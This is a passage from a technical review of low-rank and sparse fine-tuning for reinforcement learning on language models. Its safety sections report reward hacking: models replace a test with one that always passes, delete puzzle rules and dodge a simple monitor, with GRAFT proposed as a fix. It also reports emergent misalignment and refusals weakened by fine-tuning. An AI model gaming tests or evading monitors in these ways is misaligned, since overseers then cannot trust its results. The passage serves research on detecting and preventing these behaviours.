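Yin and colleagues conclude that LoRA is a poor default and that DoRA can beat full fine-tuning. But all the methods in this table used a learning rate of 0.00001, which is ten times the rate Lu and colleagues used for full fine-tuning on school mathematics and a tenth of the rate they used for LoRA. Neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA was therefore necessarily at its best. Yin and colleagues varied the learning rate in further tests and consider their conclusions robust. Kazakov and Javat's three-seed comparison is less favourable to DoRA, which averaged 74.4% against 73.2% for full fine-tuning. Each method's scores varied between seeds by far more than this 1.2-point difference.

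The study also found that very small updates, including VeRA and rank-1 adapters, limited what the model could learn. This conflicts with Thinking Machines Lab's results at rank 1. Methods that train few parameters often need larger steps, so the shared learning rate may partly explain this result too.

PiSSA's failure was much more dramatic. It splits the original matrix W₀ into two parts,

W = (W₀ − BA) + BA,

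where BA initially contains the strongest directions of W₀. Training changes only BA and keeps the remainder frozen. The model starts out unchanged, but every update acts on its strongest directions. Yin and colleagues attribute the collapse to a conflict with reinforcement learning's tendency to leave those directions alone, which Zhu and colleagues had described.

MiLoRA's result casts doubt on this explanation. MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions, which should suit reinforcement learning, but the model still lost more than half of its original score. Step size is another possible cause, at least for PiSSA in Zhu and colleagues' runs. PiSSA's starting matrices have much larger entries than LoRA's, so the same learning rate changes W by more. The cause is uncertain, but an adapter that works well in supervised training can destroy a model when trained with a reward.

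### What has to fit in memory

Full fine-tuning commonly uses 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the 16-bit weight, two for its gradient, four for a 32-bit copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two running averages. Seven billion weights therefore need 112 gigabytes. The table shows the memory, in gigabytes, for full fine-tuning, a rank-16 LoRA adapter and a random mask of 1% of the weights.

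| Held in memory | All weights | LoRA | 1% mask, all gradients stored | 1% mask, other gradients discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Adapter, or positions in the mask | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradients | 14 | 0.1 | 14 | 0.1 |
| 32-bit copy of what is trained | 28 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two running averages | 56 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 112 | about 15 | about 29 | about 15 |

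A mask that trains 1% of the weights might seem to need 1% of the memory, but the frozen weights must still be there to run the model. The gradients are a further problem. For a layer that multiplies its input x by W, the gradient is

∇W = Σ g xᵀ,

where the sum runs over all tokens and g is the gradient at the layer's output. Graphics processors calculate this as one large matrix multiplication that produces every entry at once. Picking out a scattered 1% of the entries needs special code and may be no faster. A program can save memory by calculating the gradient for one matrix, keeping the selected entries and discarding the rest before moving to the next matrix. This brings the total close to LoRA's but does not avoid the calculation. The simplest implementation, which multiplies each gradient by the mask and passes it to an ordinary optimiser, saves nothing, because the optimiser still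 stores running averages for every weight.

Deletion Tuning needs more memory than LoRA but less than full fine-tuning. It trains one number for each of Llama 3 8B's 1.9 billion gate weights, so by the same accounting it needs about 46 gigabytes, compared with 128 for full fine-tuning.

These totals leave out the intermediate results needed to calculate gradients. LoRA has to store most of these too, since the gradients for its adapters pass through the frozen layers. Cui, in *MetroRL*, calls the memory needed for the policy update prohibitive when answers are long. A KL penalty usually adds another 14 gigabytes for the frozen reference model. LoRA can avoid this because switching off the adapter turns the policy back into the reference. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar work that switches adapters so that one model can fill several roles in PPO.

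According to Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as generating text with the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than generation.

### Why training is not much faster

LoRA also saves some arithmetic. Full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix: one to run the model, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer and one to calculate the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of the third, so its policy update takes about two-thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning.

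But most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, which a model has to do one token at a time. *NgramRL* (2026), which proposes a faster way to generate them, reports that this stage can exceed 70% of the time for a GRPO step. If a 100-second step spends 70 seconds generating answers and 30 on the update, cutting the update time by a third saves only 10 seconds. Changing the number of trained parameters also made little difference in Kazakov and Javat's runs, where LoRA took 13.1 hours at rank 8 and 12.4 hours at rank 16.

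LoRA's larger saving comes from using fewer or cheaper processors. *Tina* (Neiswanger, April 2025) reported that LoRA had raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME to 43.3%, at a cost of about $9, including evaluation.

### Training every weight cheaply

Full fine-tuning has also since become much cheaper. *PocketRL*, which Du released in November 2026, trains a seven-billion-weight model on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The run took less than eight hours and cost $4.71, which Du says is less than 9% of the cost of training comparable models. A 27-billion-weight model needs four of these cards.

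PocketRL compresses the gradient instead of restricting which weights can change. In the formula for ∇W above, each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If those inputs lie mostly along a few hundred directions, PocketRL can store how far each row extends along those directions and discard the rest. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 256 directions, this takes about two million numbers instead of 16.8 million, and half of the two million describe the directions. PocketRL finds the directions from the inputs with a QR factorisation, a standard way of extracting independent directions from a set of vectors. Du shows that these directions retain much more of the gradient than the random ones used in earlier methods.

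The optimiser's running averages are compressed in the same way. PocketRL also uses the same 16-bit weights for training and generating answers, and adds the extra half byte per weight to carry rounding errors. At 2.5 bytes each, seven billion weights take 17.5 gigabytes, which leaves nearly half of the card free. Overall, the method reduces memory use by 84%. It only approximates ordinary full fine-tuning because it loses any part of the gradient outside the stored directions, but the trained model was competitive with others of its size.

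*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compresses gradients. Before applying each update, it estimates how far the update would move the policy, and it shrinks updates that are too large. It reduced average training memory by up to 45.7% without lowering performance. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, it trained a 27-billion-weight model for over 1,100 steps, where ordinary Adam ran out of memory.

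A simpler option is to replace Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and needs no running averages. This would remove 56 of the 112 gigabytes in the table above. SGD works badly in supervised training of large language models, but *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that it matches or beats the usual version of Adam in reinforcement learning. SGD also changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, although all of them were trainable.

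If the available hardware has enough memory to train every weight, saving memory is no longer a reason to accept lower accuracy from a small update. The remaining practical advantages of adapters are that they are easier to move, store and serve.

### Moving and serving adapters

Large training runs often use separate machines to generate answers and to update the model. With full fine-tuning, the trainer may have to send all 14 gigabytes of a seven-billion-weight model after each update. A rank-1 adapter is only a few megabytes. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system that sends only the adapter, through ordinary shared storage, so the machines don't need a fast direct connection.

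Full fine-tuning can also be done with less data sent from the trainer to the machines that generate answers. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a method that sends about a hundredth of the usual amount. The machines that generate answers store each weight in only eight bits, so most updates are too small to change the rounded value, and the trainer sends only the few that do change it.

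After training, a server can use many LoRA adapters with one copy of the base model. If three users want three different versions, the server calculates Wx for all three requests together and then adds each version's correction, (α / r) · B(Ax). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the correction adds less than 1% to the arithmetic. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes MARLaaS, a system that uses the same idea during training, so that one task can generate answers while another updates its adapter.

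Sparse updates are also small to store. A Deletion Tuning mask for Llama 3 8B takes 8.4 megabytes, compared with 10.0 for a rank-1 adapter and about 30,600 for a full checkpoint. But the server switches tasks by setting weights in the base model to zero, so requests for different versions cannot share computation as easily as with LoRA.

### Merging models trained with rewards

Instead of serving several specialised models, an engineer might want to merge them into one without more training. The simplest way is to average their weights. If two models started from the same weights θ₀ and training changed them by δ₁ and δ₂, the average is

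θ₀ + ½δ₁ + ½δ₂.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that merging worked badly for models trained with verifiable rewards. Sparse updates had seemed well suited to merging, because two models that changed different weights should interfere with each other less. The table shows accuracy in percent for public models that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
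|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Two reinforcement learning models | 87.3 and 90.8 | 72.5 and 80.1 |
| Average of their weights | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Two supervised models | 86.8 and 86.2 | 71.5 and 45.5 |
| Average of their weights | 94.2 | 71.9 |

Averaging the two reinforcement learning models produced a model worse than either of them and worse than the one they started from. Averaging the two supervised models worked much better on GSM8K, but on MATH it only restored the starting model's score, which one of the two had fallen far below. With smaller models, the average of the supervised pair scored below the pair's mean on MATH, so supervised models do not always average well either.

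The damage can also spread to other skills. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of a mathematics model and a programming model, each with 1.5 billion weights and trained by reinforcement learning. The averaged model solved 15.2% of HumanEval's problems, while the original models had solved 32.9% and 36.6%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from merging reinforcement learning models to separate runs finding different routes to the same reward. In two such models, the changes to each layer were nearly at right angles to each other. That alone doesn't explain the damage, since averaging halves two unrelated improvements and should still leave a smaller improvement. Their other evidence is more relevant, though it comes from a two-dimensional picture of a single layer. In the small reinforcement learning models, the internal signals occupied a narrow region, and merging moved them to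 its unstable edge. The supervised models shared a broader region that also contained their average.

They also propose a partial fix. Where the two runs moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the model whose answers are more sensitive to that weight. For the pair in the table, this raised the merged model's scores to 86.6% and 70.8%, still below those of the better original model.

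The experiments merged complete models and did not test whether LoRA adapters trained with a reward would combine any better. Keeping the adapters separate avoids the merging problem. If a single final model is essential, developers can use the specialist models as its teachers in further training, as Moonshot and Nvidia did.

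## Can a small update still make a model unsafe?

Small adapters can make a model unsafe. A rank-1 adapter can learn to exploit a faulty reward, or make a model behave badly on subjects absent from the adapter's training data. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even when nearly all the original weights stay frozen. But developers can also use adapters to make models safer, either by adding safety training through one or by confining unwanted behaviour to one and then deleting that adapter.

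### When the reward is wrong

A policy that keeps maximising the score from a learned reward model will eventually find answers that the reward model rates highly and people would not. This is over-optimisation, and the classic measurement of it dates from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It supplied the preference labels, a second reward model (the proxy) learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning it followed

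R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors catch up sooner. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| KL from the start (nats) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
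| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0.0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Whatever the constants, the gain falls to zero when the KL reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout, so the decline can't be detected from the training reward.

The models in that study are now old, but later work found the same shape elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the policy's distance from its starting point and the amount of preference data as two separate budgets. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no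 clear law for it. How far a policy can safely move may therefore depend as much on the data behind the reward as on the training method.

### Does limiting the update delay the fall?

Because the curve depends on KL, any method that keeps the KL small should stop the policy from passing the peak, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that stopping training earlier would have worked about as well.

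A low rank probably has a similar effect at best. In Rottman and colleagues' runs, low-rank adapters stayed closer to the starting model at a fixed learning rate, so they should reach the peak later. Raising the learning rate, as LoRA users normally do, could cancel the delay. The closest test is Gernitis's student project, where reward hacking ruined accuracy at every rank, but it did not use a reward model fitted to human preferences. Whether a sparse update delays the fall is an open question.

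A tight limit may also worsen one kind of error, which is relying on simple features of the preference data, such as the length of an answer. In the DPO study, smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on these features. If longer answers tended to win the comparisons, a policy that can change only slightly may learn to write longer answers before it learns anything subtler. Correcting for length in the objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

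*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces a weakness in DPO's built-in KL control to the fixed dataset. Part of the DPO loss penalises the policy for changing the probability of the preferred answer much more than that of the rejected one. If both answers come from the current policy, this part pulls the policy back in the same direction as a KL penalty. With stored answers, this is true only near the start of training. As the policy drifts, the loss restrains it only on the stored answers and can push probability towards answers that nobody has compared.

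Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] · [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

with a limit on extreme values. A pair whose answers have both become half as likely gets a weight of 0.25, so training pays less attention to answers the model no longer gives. This reduced over-optimisation most when β was small and the KL constraint therefore weak. Yoon and colleagues got more from the same KL by selecting tokens, as described earlier. Both methods change what the model learns from, and leave the number of trainable weights alone.

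Developers increasingly retrain the reward model on new answers from the current policy, which should correct its errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this loop can fail even with a KL penalty in the objective. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers dominate the data for the next reward model. Retraining on them can reinforce the error. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. In tests that included a one-billion-weight Llama model, the team prevented the collapse by adding a penalty that makes the policy account for its influence on the next reward model.

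### Narrow training, broad effects

Even with a correct reward or a perfectly fitted set of examples, a model may also learn something unintended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, and nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

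Researchers showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter is enough to make a model unsafe. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, reuses their design on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and trains it on risky financial advice. The smallest version has a single rank-1 adapter with fewer than 20,000 trained parameters. Its scaling factor α/r is 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters in the same study, so each trained parameter has a large effect on the model.

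In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. For each rank, they sampled 800 answers to eight open-ended questions and had another model judge them.

| LoRA rank | Coherent and misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
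| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

The smallest update did the most damage outside the training task. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave a rate of 0.3%, which stayed low across a range of learning rates and up to three passes through the data. The exact LoRA figures are less certain because rank 32 gave 3.4% in the study's main comparison.

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern by what each method can learn. Writing insecure code on request is a specific skill, which a large update can learn separately. A rank-1 update is too small for that, so it strengthens a direction already present in the model's internal signals, one associated with a malicious character. Such a character writes somewhat worse code and also answers other questions badly. Measurements of the internal signals support this explanation. Low-rank training moved the signals towards that direction, and full fine-tuning moved them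 slightly away.

Small updates are not always the riskier choice. On Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly harmful medical advice produced misaligned answers 22% of the time. These results all come from supervised training on bad examples. Training with a reward may carry a similar risk, since *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking can generalise to deception and sabotage.

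The rank-1 results show that a small update can still change a model's behavior well beyond the subject it was trained on. If the single direction that training changes represents something as general as the character the model adopts, the change will affect almost everything the model does. Tests on the trained subject alone would miss this, and in these runs their results would have looked reassuring, because the rank-1 model wrote insecure code in only 1.4% of its answers to the open-ended questions.

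Limits on behaviour have worked better than limits on parameters. In *Selective Generalization*, Clarke, Cocola and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment with a small amount of alignment data. Mixing that data into the training set was not enough. A KL penalty calculated on the alignment data beat more sophisticated methods, although every method traded some of the new capability for better alignment. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, it cut the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero. Steering the model away from the malicious direction during training is less dependable, and with the medical data it roughly doubled the rate, from 24% to 50%.

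### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. *Skin-Deep* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on between 5 and 200 harmless examples and then gave the models harmful requests. Several of the seven models had refused almost all such requests before training, but after training on ten examples, every one of them complied with nearly all. Ten harmless examples can hardly teach a model anything about dangerous subjects, so the models must already have had the knowledge, and the training made them less likely to refuse.

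Small updates on harmful data also make models unsafe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that 72% to 79% of attacks succeeded against a Qwen model with seven billion weights after ordinary LoRA training on such data, and a model twice the size did no better.

Reasoning data is a more practical worry because so many developers train on it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the problem with 10,000 worked solutions written by a reasoning model. A keyword search flagged 1.5% of them, nearly all for mentioning the poison ricin in a science question. Filtering can't help when the data contains no harmful examples, so many developers add safety training after the reasoning training. The opposite problem appears at that stage.

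### Safety training through LoRA

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the reasoning ability a model loses during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the model's reasoning score before the training minus its score afterward.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid the tax by training only a small adapter. They started from models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Each example answer had a one-line thought saying that the model should not answer, then a refusal. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests, and reasoning on AIME, science questions and two programming benchmarks.

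Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. At seven billion weights, the best LoRA checkpoints matched the original model on three of the four reasoning tests and scored slightly lower on the fourth, science. Their safety score was about 0.03 below that of full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 14 billion weights, LoRA was as safe as full fine-tuning but caused a small, persistent loss in reasoning. Ranks 1 to 8 gave similar reasoning scores, while rank 64 was worse on both reasoning and safety. Adapting a single MLP matrix in each of the middle layers worked nearly as well as adapting every layer.

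The comparison probably overstates LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning. Every run used the same learning rate, 0.00005, and full fine-tuning might have taught refusals with less damage at a lower rate.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, report exact scores for ordinary instruction-tuned models. They trained on 4,000 attack prompts with safe answers and added 12,000 general examples for one version of full fine-tuning. They measured attack success, the percentage of WildJailbreak test prompts that drew a harmful answer.

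| Model and refusal training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| All weights, with general data | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, with general data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 |
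| LoRA, safety data only | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |

LoRA kept nearly all of the mathematics score and still blocked most attacks, though its advantage was smaller with DPO. On the Qwen model, LoRA kept more of the mathematics score than full fine-tuning on the same safety data (71.6% against 66.4%), but attacks succeeded more often (29.4% of the time against 16.0%).

Llama's 9.3% on MMLU is far below the 25% or so that guessing would score on its four-option questions. A model that scores so far below chance is failing to answer, and Mou and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found the same problem in programming. The standard test software begins the model's answer with a line that introduces the code. They removed that line because it stopped the fully fine-tuned model from refusing and so raised its score. Some of the safety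 tax is therefore excessive refusal, and the models may still be able to reason. Users go without an answer either way, but a developer could fix excessive refusal by adding harmless requests to the safety data.

Why would a low-rank update spare the model's other abilities? Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a simplified linear model in which the old and new tasks use separate directions. If the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the error on the old task is at most about

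C · Δ / D.

C is the error of a model that always outputs zero. D measures how evenly the old task spreads over its directions, and equals the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 10 and 4 give D = 1.16, while a hundred equal strengths give D = 100. With three spare ranks and D = 100, the error on the old task rises by at most 3% of C. With D = 1.16, the formula guarantees nothing. Refusal seems to need few directions and reasoning seems to need many, so safety training of reasoning models would be a favourable case.

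LoRA gave a poor trade-off on an instruction-following Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The theory suggests one explanation, which is that LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved is simpler. But LoRA worked well on the models in the table, which also follow instructions, so the Qwen model's size may be a better explanation.

*SAVeR²*, published in November 2026, uses a different method for the same goal. It first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally trains with several verifiable rewards. The last stage should help with this goal because training on a model's own answers tends to limit forgetting.

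### GRAFT: routing bad behaviour into removable parameters

A separate adapter can also hold behaviour that the developer wants to discard. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed controlling which parameters learn from which data, so that a capability ends up in a known part of the network. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues, including researchers at the MATS programme and Anthropic, applied the idea to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning).

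GRAFT leaves the reward alone and uses a monitor only to decide which parameters to update. The obvious alternative is to have the monitor read the model's answers and deduct reward for every hack it detects, but that penalty teaches the model to hack in ways the monitor misses.

1. Freeze the model and add two sets of new neurons to every MLP. One is the retain adapter and the other the forget adapter.
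2. Sample answers with both adapters switched on, and let the monitor flag the hacks it can detect.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged answers. On flagged answers, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself on "anchor" tasks, ideally ones that offer no opportunity to hack.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

Suppose that in a group of four answers, an honest solution and a flagged hack each earn a reward of 1, and two failures earn 0. GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the unflagged answers, 1/3, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole group, 0.5. The honest solution and the hack each get an advantage of +1.33, and each failure gets −0.67. The retain adapter learns from the honest solution and the failures, whose advantages sum to zero. The forget adapter learns from all four answers and counts the hack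 twice. The optimiser also has to change, because Adam adjusts for the size of recent gradients and would partly undo the doubling.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to write a program that combined given numbers to reach a target, and return the function that tested the program. It earned the reward if the program passed that test. Although this reward is verifiable, the model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these tricks.

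With no countermeasure, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. A penalty for flagged answers stopped this, but the model then deleted the rule in about 26% of answers, while the monitor flagged no hacking. Under GRAFT, the model with both adapters replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. Deleting the forget adapter brought hacking of every kind close to zero. On a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. This result depended on routing the hacking into the forget adapter during training. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of its answers.

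Six toy tasks with a model of 135 million weights gave similar results. In one, the model answered simple questions and could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor caught all of these words except "indeed", and a penalty taught the model to say "indeed" constantly. Across the six tasks, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method tested, and the model still did better at the intended task than it had before training.

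Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to supervised training of Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, the models trained with most methods rarely cheated, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Ward and colleagues ran each method only once.

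Deleting the forget adapter also removes hacks that the monitor never caught, and the reason for this is less clear. In the puzzle, the detected trick already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find others. That can't explain the supervised results, where the data was fixed. There, the forget adapter may have made all hacking more likely during training, which would leave less for the retain adapter to learn, or it may have received most of each update. The team describes its evidence for both explanations as limited. GRAFT did beat inoculation adapters, a related method. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes this method, in which a LoRA adapter carries the unwanted trait while the rest of the training takes place.

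GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a reward penalty, perhaps because some of the useful skill ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. If the model with both adapters starts hacking every time, it produces no honest answers to learn from. Without anchor tasks, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks. Hacking can also persist if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones.

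The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were bound to fail. Commercial developers are more likely to use a language model as the monitor, whose mistakes would be harder to characterise. The largest model trained with a reward had eight billion weights and gave single answers, but many serious reward hacks occur when agents work through long tasks.

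The method also needs some detected hacks to start from. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version that doesn't use them. One adapter starts in a direction associated with hacking, which is taken from synthetic pairs of examples. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking. Methods that use labelled hacks do better, but people can't label hacks they haven't anticipated.

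## What does a gain on a narrow benchmark show?

A benchmark gain is the difference between two scores, so an error in the starting score distorts it as much as an error in the final one. Most claims about small updates rest on gains on a few mathematics tests. Several well-known gains shrink when the original model is tested more carefully. Even the gain that remains may come from better formatting, or from test problems the model saw during pretraining.

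### The starting score

In Morris and colleagues' best-known result, training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a gain of 15 points. In their main table, where training used harder problems, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points.

They copied the untrained and fully fine-tuned rows of that table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained ten base models with one simple recipe. In that paper, the same figures are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before Alibaba's instruction training. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6% on GSM8K for the Instruct version. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested the Instruct version on the other five benchmarks. The last column of the table combines these two sources. All figures are percentages.

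| Test | Start, as reported | 13 parameters | All weights | Share of full gain | Untrained Instruct model, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 103 | 91.6 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 74 | 77.1 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 38.6 | 11 | 34.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 60 | 38.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 76 | 12.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 52.8 |
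| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66 | 51.2 |

The untrained Instruct model has a slightly higher average score than the 13-parameter model, though the test conditions differed, so a one-point gap means little. If training started from the Instruct model, as the paper states, this table is no evidence that training 13 parameters improved it. If training started from the base model, the label is wrong and the gain is real, but instruction training produces about the same gain. Kulkarni and colleagues found that training improved the base version far more than the Instruct version, so the starting model matters a great deal here.

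Answer format can lower a starting score much further. In Lu and colleagues' Deletion Tuning experiments, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 1.2% to 54.4% on GSM8K. A copy of Meta's model card on NVIDIA's site lists the same model, without this tuning, at 44.4% when the prompt includes eight solved problems. Measured from there, the gain is 10 points instead of 53. For the 3B model, which the card lists at 77.7%, the gain falls from 28 points to 3.8. Solved examples may help with reasoning as well as format, so the comparison is not exact. But a model that solves 44% of the problems with examples and 1% without them is mostly failing to give its answers in a format the checker accepts.

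Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official figures and standardised tests, and found most of them far too low. One of the seven papers reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting score at 51.7%, which reduces the gain from 36.8 points to 21.1. Alibaba's Instruct version of the same model scores 74.7%, slightly more than the model trained on one problem.

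A commenter on the forum version of the critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, fairly objected that better test software might raise the trained model's score as much as the baseline's, leaving the gain unchanged. Settling this would require testing both models in the same software, but the critics knew of no public copies of the trained models. The commenter concluded that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

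### What a share of the gain conceals

Papers on small updates often report the share of the full fine-tuning gain that the small update recovers, as Hong did for single layers. On the six-test average, training 13 parameters recovers 9.8 of 14.9 points, or 66%, and training 196 recovers 87%. The share for 13 parameters varies widely between tests. On GSM8K it is 103%, but full fine-tuning gained only 3.5 points there, so a one-point change in the small update's score would move the share by 29 percentage points. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, it is 11%, or 1.4 of 12.9 points.

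A starting score that is too low also inflates the share, because both methods get credit for fixing the format. Deletion Tuning appears to recover 90% of the full gain on Llama 3.2 1B, but the share is 62% with the starting score from the model card. Under-training the full model also inflates the share, because it shrinks the gain that the small update is measured against. Reporting the starting score, the small update's score and the full model's score avoids these problems.

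### Thirty problems

The 2024 AIME has 30 problems. For a test with n problems and a true success rate p, the standard error of one run is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model that solves five of AIME's 30 problems scores 16.7% with a standard error of about 7 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 3% and 30%. For a model that scores 92% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is below one point. A simple average of six tests gives AIME and GSM8K equal weight. With one run per test, AIME and the 40-problem AMC set alone give that average a standard error of about 1.7 points.

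Repeating a test and averaging the scores reduces the effect of chance in which answers the model samples, but not in which problems the test contains. Zeng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0% on AIME in a single run and 24.0% on average over 32 runs. They used the single-run score in their six-test average, which Morris and colleagues then included in their own table. Using the 32-run score instead lowers the full fine-tuning average from 59.5% to 56.8%. TinyLoRA with 392 parameters then trails by 4.0 points rather than 6.7, though its own AIME score is also uncertain.

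Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME and AMC. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Five may not be enough, because the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ.

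Training the model again with a new random seed adds further variation, which repeated testing of one finished model can't reveal. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a LoRA study on a model with 35 billion weights, the differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe. The study estimated that it needed about 11 seeds per method to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. The usual rule of thumb gives nearly the same ratio:

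seeds per method ≈ 16 · s² / Δ²,

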